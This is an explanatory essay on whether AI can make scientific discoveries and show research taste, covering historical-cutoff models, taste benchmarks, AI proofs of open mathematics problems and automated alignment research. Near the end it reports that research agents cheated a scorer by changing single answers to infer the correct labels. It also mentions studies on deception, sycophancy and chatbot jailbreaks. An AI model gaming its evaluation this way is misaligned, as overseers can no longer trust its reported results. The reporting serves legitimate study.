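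Talkie also picked up facts from after 1930. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president and list his New Deal laws, and the larger one can give some facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but misdated books and modern introductions to old ones got through. They also used a modern language model, Claude, to grade Talkie's answers while teaching it to follow instructions. After this training, the smaller version wrote in the style of an internet list.

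### What a pass or a failure would show

If a model like Talkie failed to find general relativity, we could conclude little about AI in general, because its training data is so limited. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Talkie and 700 times as many as GPT-1900. Much of the old text is also in poor condition. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from standard machine transcriptions of old books as from human ones. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. They expect to collect more than a trillion tokens eventually, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Their collection is also almost entirely in English, while Einstein and Minkowski wrote in German.

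A failure would mean more if the same model had first passed an easier test. Testers could give it the equivalence principle and the mathematics of curved space and ask it to derive the consequences. If it couldn't do that, we wouldn't know whether it failed the full problem because it lacked originality or because it couldn't do the physics.

A pass would also be suspicious, because text from after the cutoff may have leaked into Talkie's training data. If one token in 100,000 came from after the cutoff, that would be 2.6 million tokens, or roughly 20 books. One popular account of the 1919 eclipse, which confirmed that the Sun bends starlight, might be enough to reveal the idea. More filtering helps, but nobody can read all 260 billion tokens to make sure that no later text remains.

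The prompt can give the answer away too. Consider four questions that testers might ask a model with a 1911 library:

- What is the most important unsolved problem in physics?
- How can Newton's theory of gravity be reconciled with special relativity?
- What follows if a person in free fall can't detect gravity?
- What equations relate the curvature of spacetime to the matter in it?

A model that derived general relativity from the first question would have done something close to what Einstein did. The fourth question gives the model the central idea, so it only has to do the mathematics. Reports of success or failure should therefore always include the full prompt.

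Even the second question contains a hint that the problem has a solution. Einstein spent much of his last 30 years looking for a theory that would unify gravity and electromagnetism, and never found one. Nobody would choose that problem for an Einstein test. The testers know in advance which of the puzzles of 1911 was ready to be solved, so the test barely measures the ability to choose a problem.

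Testers also know the answer when they grade. If a model writes 10,000 theories and one of them is general relativity, testers will recognise it, but a physicist in 1915 would have had 10,000 theories to check. A fairer test would make the model choose which one to submit. The model could check its theories against the evidence Einstein used, a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century.

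### Is forming the axioms the bottleneck?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models would fail the test for a deeper reason. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises his argument, which uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from given rules, induction is generalising from examples, and abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy accepts that AI is good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, and that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best fits a patient's symptoms. But he thinks they can't invent a kind of explanation that nobody has put into words yet. He thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions,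 or axioms, but that forming those axioms is the bottleneck.

One of Zahavy's reasons is that models learn by reducing their errors, and Newton's theory was so accurate that in Einstein's day there was hardly any error to reduce. Astronomers had tried to explain one remaining error, a drift in Mercury's orbit, with an unseen planet called Vulcan, and Zahavy expects that a program designed to fit the data would have done the same. Einstein instead imagined what a falling person would feel. Zahavy concludes that a machine would need something similar, such as an internal simulation of the physical world.

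The point about data is strong, and it fits the orbit experiments, where the network without Newton's law was more accurate. But physicists also had a contradiction between two theories to work with. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. A program could detect this contradiction by deduction, without new measurements. Einstein's thought experiment is also easy to describe in words, so it isn't obvious that a machine would need to simulate a body to come up with it.

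In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) look at what AI has achieved in physics so far and reach a conclusion similar to Zahavy's. They divide discoveries into new solutions, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks or principles, and find AI examples of the first two but put only a question mark under the third. They think the missing skill is posing the right questions and inventing principles to guide a theory before the data require one.

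*How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) encodes parts of Einstein's style of discovery and his theoretical preferences as explicit rules, which could guide a program that helps physicists build theories. This is the closest anyone has come to a version of BACON for Einstein's kind of thinking, but it shares BACON's weakness, because people chose the rules after seeing which ones had worked.

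Hassabis's version of the test wouldn't settle the argument with Zahavy, because a library that runs to 1911 includes the equivalence principle. A model that passed could have taken this axiom, the most important one, from the library and deduced much of the rest, which Zahavy already thinks is possible. To test his claim, the library would have to end before December 1907, when Einstein published the principle, so that the model would have to produce it independently.

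## Judging which research is worth doing

An Einstein test starts from a problem that everyone now knows was worth solving. Working scientists have to choose what to work on without that knowledge, when most of the options will probably fail and it may take years to find out which. Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results.

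Taste includes choosing problems, predicting which ideas will solve them, and knowing when to stop. Suppose one in ten of a scientist's ideas works, and she needs two years to try an idea fully. In 20 years she can try ten ideas and expect one success. If she learned to pick ideas that work one time in five, she could expect two. If she instead learned to recognise a failing idea after three months, ideas would take her 0.425 years on average (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 2). She could then try 47 ideas and expect 4.7 successes. With both skills she could expect 6.7, and choosing more important problems would make each success worth more. Several of Shockley's hurdles, such as thinking of a good problem and judging when to stop, are matters of taste.

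Real scientists can't recognise failure so reliably, and stopping too early can waste time as well. In 1912 Einstein considered equations very close to those of general relativity. He rejected them for mistaken reasons and spent about three years on others before returning to them.

### How scientists seem to acquire taste

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists rely heavily on tacit knowledge. One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of the lean. A physicist can write down the formula for that curve, but most cyclists have never seen it, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi thought apprentices learn this kind of skill by watching a master, and pick up even the rules that the master doesn't know he follows.

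The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear case in the early 1970s, when several British laboratories were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None got one working from written sources alone. All those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. The most motivated laboratories probably made the most phone calls, so their motivation may explain part of this pattern. But it doesn't easily explain why no laboratory succeeded without contact, and Collins could identify some of the knowledge that the written sources left out. For example, certain electrical leads had to be short, and people had built working lasers without realising that this mattered.

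Collins's case shows that people can pass on skills they can't describe. But building a laser differs from having taste in research problems, because a builder soon finds out whether the laser works, while someone who chooses the wrong problem may not find out for ten years.

Harriet Zuckerman studied Nobel laureates, who are more likely to have exceptional taste in research. Of 92 laureates who had done their prize-winning research in the United States by 1972, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students or junior colleagues. Those she interviewed said they had learned standards and ways of thinking from these masters more than facts. We would expect this if laureates teach taste, but also if they teach nothing and instead attract the best students and choose among them. Zuckerman stressed that masters and apprentices sought each other out.

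Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi (2020) tried to separate these explanations with data on about 37,000 mentors and protégés. They matched mentors who later won a major prize with mentors who didn't but had similar records when they trained their students. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes or reach similar distinction. These students can't have chosen their mentors for prizes not yet awarded. But matching removes only the selection that the researchers could measure, and an ambitious student might notice that a professor is unusually good long before it shows in any database. A prizewinner can also later nominate former students for prizes.

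The protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors. If mentors mainly passed on knowledge of a topic, we would expect the opposite. The result fits better with students learning how to choose research problems, although unusually able students may also be the ones who move to different topics.

The deaths of star scientists provide a cleaner comparison, because people don't choose collaborators by when they will die. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) studied 112 star life scientists who died while still active. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% compared with that of similar scientists and did not recover. The effect depended more on how close a collaborator's ideas were to the star's than on whether they worked in the same place. Selection can't easily explain the fall, so the stars must have been contributing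 something to their collaborators' work.

However, the study measures what collaborators lost when a star died, and they would have kept any taste they had fully learned from the star. The lasting decline suggests that the stars supplied something their collaborators hadn't learned to supply themselves, perhaps a stream of new ideas. None of these studies measured taste directly. The evidence that people learn it from mentors is plausible but indirect, and nobody has a course that reliably produces it.

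### Predicting which idea will work

Predicting which of two ideas will work better is the easiest part of taste to test, because experiments can settle the answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and had a language model predict which had done better on most of the tests in the paper. They removed the results from the descriptions and made sure at least one method in each of their 1,585 test pairs had appeared after the model's training data ended.

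Without special training, the language models of the time did no better than guessing, even when they could search earlier papers. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs with known winners, and its accuracy rose from about 52% to 77%.

They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that gets computers to handle text. On 45 difficult pairs, the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raises the experts' score to 60%, but this overstates their accuracy because Wen and colleagues picked these people using the same 45 pairs. The experts were also more easily misled by complicated mathematics.

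On average, each expert agreed with the majority on 75% of the pairs. This is weak evidence of consensus, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time.

The trained system reproduces part of taste, at least for comparisons of this kind, but it doesn't show how taste works. When Wen and colleagues trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell back to about 48%. The system learned from 6,000 results, but not in the form of an argument that a student could follow.

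People can badly misjudge a research idea when they have only read it. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had NLP researchers review research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas more novel. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other researchers reviewed the results. Scores for the model's ideas fell much more than those for the human ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared. Wen and colleagues' system predicted the better of two ideas from this project 63.6% of the time, although none of the results had been published.

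*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether newer models can choose among their own ideas. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven recent NLP papers and proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five. They estimated each experiment's probability of reaching a threshold they had chosen, and ranked the five experiments in each set. A separate AI system then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

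This design avoids a common problem. A laboratory that runs only the experiments it likes best never learns whether the rejected ones were better. Three language models, acting as auditors, judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. A model's first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. The models' forecasts were also no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals. The reading and searching that led to a proposal didn't measurably help the model judge it.

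The models also tended to propose the same experiments. About 44% of the experiments appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models wrote from the paper alone, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, whether working alone or in teams. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did better, proposing two thirds of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper.

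The auditors were language models too, and two of the three had also proposed experiments. Each experiment was limited to 45 minutes on one graphics processor, so the study provides little evidence about choosing a project that will take a person three years.

### Predicting which papers other scientists will value

A research idea can work and still not matter to anyone. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise importance, using citations as the measure. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period but with one paper cited much more than the other. They then rewarded the model for picking the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

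On 1,000 test pairs, the trained model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. It did as well on papers from 2025, which appeared after its training data. It could also predict which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores (88.5%), so it had learned more than a quirk of citation counts. The training still helped when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same professor, so the model wasn't just recognising famous names. But GPT-5.4, without this training, got 81.6% on the same pairs, only 11 fewer correct answers.

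These scores are impressive, but the task is easier than choosing a project. An abstract describes a finished paper and often includes its main result, whereas a scientist has to choose a project before either exists. A judge can also score well by learning which topics are popular. In one example, the model correctly picked a paper on a general training algorithm over one on generating training data, partly because it expected interest in the algorithm to last longer. That is a sensible reason, but it would apply equally to a mediocre paper on the same topic.

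Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. Three language models preferred its ideas to the ones it proposed before training in 81.5% of comparisons. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the result is open to the same doubt as the first study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto.

### Predicting what experienced researchers prefer

Another approach is to ask researchers which proposals they would rather see someone pursue. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

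The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. At first, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 23% they made different predictions, for example about how widely a technique would work. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

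Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built their test from pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores supported that researcher's preference 77% of the time, and 83% of the time for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

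The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. The other models, including some that do very well on other tests, scored within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

Part of the gap comes from a specific mistake. Each proposal answered a question, and the models often focused on how well it did so, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. If this figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only about four of the other 18 pairs, where chance would give about nine. A model that does much worse than chance is consistently applying a different standard, and developers may find that easier to fix than a lack of judgement.

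The 77% measures how well fairly junior researchers agree with each other about the clearest cases. Nobody has given the test to people with outstanding records, so we don't know whether they would score higher or lower.

Some differences between researchers' preferences are stable enough to learn. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate the same 2,000 ideas, and trained a separate predictor on each one's ratings. The predictors trained on a PhD researcher's own ratings correctly ordered 77% and 80% of that person's pairs of ideas, while those trained on a language model's ratings ordered only 46% to 67% correctly. But a predictor trained on one PhD researcher's ratings did almost as well on the other's, at about 75%. The two researchers mostly had similar preferences, and the language models' preferences were somewhat different.

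### Predicting what researchers will do next

Scientists also reveal their preferences through what they do. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) showed eight models the goal and results of a recent machine learning project, along with two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and one taken from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders. Depending on the model, it chose the authors' step both times for 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random answers. In a small pilot, people who saw each pair in only one order chose the authors' step 61% of the time.

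Trehan and Chopra treat a model's disagreement with a paper's authors as a preference rather than an error, since the model's direction might be better. In one case, a team that had developed an efficient training method wanted to build it into existing software, while GPT-5.2 Pro preferred to test whether it worked more generally. Both choices are reasonable. Several models also shared preferences that the papers' authors didn't, and these mostly stayed the same when the question was reworded.

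In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models with whole research communities. They gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They then measured how much of the work people published in 2026 appeared among the proposals.

For each paper and proposal, a language model summarised the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A match on a rare element counts for more than a match on a common one, according to the weight

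w = −log₂ p

where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that element. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers share a problem with another paper and 4% share an approach. The weights are therefore about 1.8 and 4.6, and matching an approach counts roughly two and a half times as much as matching a problem.

The models reached 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. The human level is itself low, because researchers rarely duplicate each other. By this measure, other papers from 2026 covered only about 12% of the content of a typical human paper, and the models' proposals covered about 2%. The models came much closer to the human level on problems than on approaches. For example, both people and models identified that some large networks waste time fetching parts of themselves from memory. The human researchers retrained the network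 to reuse recently fetched parts, while one model left the network unchanged and proposed software to predict which parts the network would need.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because someone who published in August 2026 could have read papers from earlier that year, which the models' library did not contain. Zhong and colleagues also mostly tested small models rather than the strongest available, so the 18% doesn't show how well the best AI systems would do.

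A bigger problem is that a model's similarity to the community was a poor guide to the quality of its proposals. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers who rated the work without knowing who had written each one gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few human ideas and received 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. This may be because vague proposals are easier to match than precise ones.

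### Recognising a wrong turn

The third part of taste, knowing when to stop, has been tested much less. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published some evidence in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. The company searched its researchers' work sessions with Claude for moments when the researcher had gone in an unproductive direction before getting back on track. It gave several models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

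Anthropic tested its models on 129 cases in which a researcher had made a poor decision. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher in 51% of them, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. This shows improvement over five months, but it doesn't show that the models have better judgement than the researchers, because the test included only cases where the researchers had chosen poorly.

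Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same comparison on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. The models had the better suggestion in only about 20% of them. If researchers take a wrong turn at one decision in ten, and a model beats them at 64% of those decisions and 20% of the others, its suggestion would be better about 24% of the time (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.20). The model's suggestions could still be useful to a researcher who suspects that something has gone wrong, but following them every time would make the work worse.

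The judge was also a version of Claude, and may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. Anthropic says that people still have an advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire taste, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. The rise from 51% to 64% is consistent with that, but the decisions tested were made within a work session. Choosing how to find out why a training run kept crashing, for example, is very different from deciding whether to spend ten years working on gravity.

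### Why the results disagree

The best model does better than people on some of these tests and barely better than a coin toss on others, mainly because the tests define a right answer differently.

| Test | Right answer | People | Best model or system |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wen and colleagues | The method that did better in experiments | 48.9% | 64.4% |
| Tong and colleagues | The paper with more citations | not tested | 82.7% |
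| Baig and colleagues | The proposal a confident researcher preferred | 77% | 60% |
| Trehan and Chopra | The next step the authors recommended | 61% | 67.5% |

Suppose a laboratory is choosing between three projects. The first would almost certainly make an existing method 2% more accurate. The second would produce a dataset that hundreds of other laboratories would use. The third would test a strange theory that is probably wrong but would change the field if it were right. A judge trained on experimental outcomes would probably pick the first, and a judge trained on citations would probably pick the second. A panel of researchers might split between these two. The third could still be the best choice, and none of these judgments would necessarily show that.

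The amount of training also matters. Wen and colleagues' system learned from 6,000 pairs and Tong and colleagues' judge from about 720,000, while most of the models in TASTE's main comparison had only general instructions, so the TASTE result may partly reflect a lack of information about what this group of researchers likes. When Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' preferences to the instructions, only some models improved, and the models often used the examples to identify which techniques a particular person favoured.

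The human scores aren't comparable either. Wen and colleagues scored their experts against experimental results, which may surprise everyone. Baig and colleagues scored researchers against other researchers, on pairs chosen because someone had a strong opinion about them. A group that shares a mistaken belief would do badly on the first test and very well on the second.

### When the exceptional researcher disagrees

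In 1982, the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a metal alloy that crystallographers thought no crystal could produce. The head of his research group asked him to leave. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, insisted for years that Shechtman was wrong. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery in 2011. A model that perfectly predicted crystallographers' opinions in 1982 would have rated his work as not worth pursuing.

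To see how this affects a test, suppose three researchers each judge 100 pairs of projects, and the community's favourite is the better project in 80 of them.

| Researcher | Agrees with the community | Picks the better project |
|---|---:|---:|
| Follows the community every time | 100 | 80 |
| Disagrees 20 times and is right in 15 | 80 | 90 |
| Disagrees 20 times and is right in 2 | 80 | 64 |

The second researcher has the best taste, because her 15 good disagreements outweigh her five bad ones. A test based on agreement ranks her below the follower and level with the third researcher, who is a crank. Tests like TASTE and IdeaTaste can show whether a model has ordinary professional judgement, but above that level a higher score may reflect more conformity rather than better taste.

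The disagreements probably also matter more than they appear to in the table. If everyone sees that a project is good, several laboratories are likely to be working on it already, so one more makes little difference. But if only one scientist sees its value, it may be decades before anyone else makes the discovery without her.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations have a similar weakness, since a paper ahead of its time may get few at first. A community's opinion can also depend on who leads it. In a later study (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen found that after a star scientist died, people who hadn't worked with the star published about 8% more in the star's field, and their additional papers were especially likely to become highly cited. The star's presence may have discouraged outsiders with good ideas.

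But disagreement is not by itself a sign of taste. Pauling, one of the greatest chemists of the century, dissented about Shechtman's crystals and was wrong. Einstein's long search for a unified theory was unpopular too, and it failed. People remember dissenters like Shechtman because they turned out to be right, so famous cases make dissent look more successful than it is.

Zhong and colleagues looked for good ideas that the community had missed by having reviewers compare proposals that matched a human paper with proposals that didn't. The two groups got almost the same overall rating (39.2 and 37.9), but reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were less likely to succeed (46.6 against 54.2). Human papers that matched none of the proposals, by contrast, did slightly better on expected success than those that matched one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker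 ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. That is probably true of most of them, but the reviewers belong to the same community, so they would probably also have missed a proposal that was brilliant in a way the community couldn't see.

A better test would score a model only on cases where its predictions differ from experts' judgments, and would use results instead of opinions to decide which were right. Kanke's experiment has part of this design, because it included the low-ranked experiments as well. A research funder could go further by taking a random sample of the proposals its reviewers had rejected, using a model to predict which would succeed, and then funding the whole sample. If the proposals the model ranked highest did much better than the others, the model would have detected something the reviewers had missed. This would work for projects that produce a clear result within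 a few years. Judging the choice of a problem like gravity might take decades, and there would be very few such cases to count.

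## AI systems on whole research projects

Tests of research taste score one decision from a project in isolation. In a whole project, every step has to succeed because, as with Shockley's hurdles, one failure can waste the rest. AI systems have now attempted many whole projects. Their results are strongest in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof, and weakest on open-ended questions that only an expert can grade.

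### Open problems in mathematics

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, keeps a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September 2026 it held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI models on 68 of the unsolved ones. Bloom chose those he thought most difficult and interesting, and only included a problem if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of the argument.

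Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved another for $247. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved three more, but 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000.

People score zero on this test by design, because Bloom only picked problems that nobody had solved. Mathematicians would score much higher on a test drawn from the 565 solved problems in his catalogue. The human comparison group is everyone who had ever tried these problems, which probably includes some of the best people in the field, but nobody knows how many of them tried or for how long. Astra solved two problems that the field had not, but this doesn't show that it is better than any particular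 mathematician.

Requiring a model to write in Lean may also hide some of what it can do. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the original could cite.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, which cover 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that most results followed one fixed procedure, which used about three hours of ChatGPT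 Pro computing per result.

The model therefore produced something publishable, by OpenAI's standard, for about 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions come to about 6% of the problems posed. A success rate this low matters much less to a laboratory that can pay for 4,000 attempts than to a person who can work on ten problems in a career.

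OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 29 November 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some serious errors among the unformalised ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed, because without them nobody can tell what kinds of problem it can solve.

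Mathematicians disagree about the quality of the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era in mathematics and mathematical physics. Both could be right, because a badly written paper may still contain a correct proof of something important.

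A correct proof may also rely more on earlier work than it first appears to. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

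Some of the problems in the October release are very specific or go against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suspect that the model posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked. If they are right, the model chose some of the problems as well as solving them, but OpenAI has published too little about its procedure for anyone to judge how well it chose.

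### Proofs that nobody fully understands

Lean confirms that a file proves the statement written at the top, but a person still has to read the statement and its definitions to check that it is the one mathematicians care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. The proof is then trivial (100 is 1 + 99), and Lean will accept it.

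In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

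In October, OpenAI claimed that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists checked that the proof's formal statement in Lean matched the problem and accepted the proof on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicists said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI has not released.

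Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, which were very complicated but had no obvious flaw. Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. On this account, the model did a great deal of expert work on a programme that a person had designed. The other half of the problem is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no similar starting point for that proof, and guesses that a solution is far off.

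The most famous of these results is the joint work of a person and an AI system. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and found every step valid. Five days after the announcement, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the statement proved in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

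Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he can't yet explain. This resembles the pair in the earlier table, in which a person handles a machine's weak step. Alpöge is an expert, so we don't know whether Claude could have done the same with an average mathematician or on its own.

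A human competitor, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still checking it. If the proof is correct, a person will have matched the AI system and its partner on the best-known problem in mathematics. This is the closest thing to a comparison with the best in a field, but it covers only one problem and one competitor.

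Inc. Russia reports that the company Axiom Math has since used Alpöge and Claude's method to claim proofs for two large classes of related functions. The company's code assumes three published theorems without proving them, so Lean's check of the conclusions holds only if those theorems are correct and correctly translated. The claims still need independent review.

People have begun to understand some of this work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which human experts have managed to understand. One mathematician called the proof's implications "staggering", so at least some of these results matter to people who understand how they work.

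### Machine-learning problems with a score

Most sciences have nothing like Lean, but some machine-learning problems come with a numerical score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave one to a team of research agents at Anthropic. A small language model labels examples and makes many mistakes. A larger model learns from these labels, and the aim is to make it perform as well as if it had learned from correct ones. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

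PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the larger model's result after training on correct labels. Suppose the small teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000. With these scores, the researchers' student in the example would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

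This is a huge difference, but the contest was uneven. The two researchers were experts but not stars, and they tuned known methods instead of inventing new ones. If each worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the task, while the agents spent 800 between them. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat in a way none of the researchers had predicted. They changed their answer to one test question and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer.

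Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on other tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and computer code. The second worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the larger model already being fairly good at the task. They also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could be due to chance, and they suspect they implemented it badly. Either way, the 0.97 result comes from one dataset and two small models.

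People also contributed to the agents' success by designing the score and giving each agent a different starting direction. Agents without assigned directions soon settled on the same few familiar methods and ended with lower scores.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a larger study, came to a different conclusion about human guidance. Agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, tested it, saw the score and tried again.

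For comparison, 28 researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of these problems, but they were not selected for outstanding records. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

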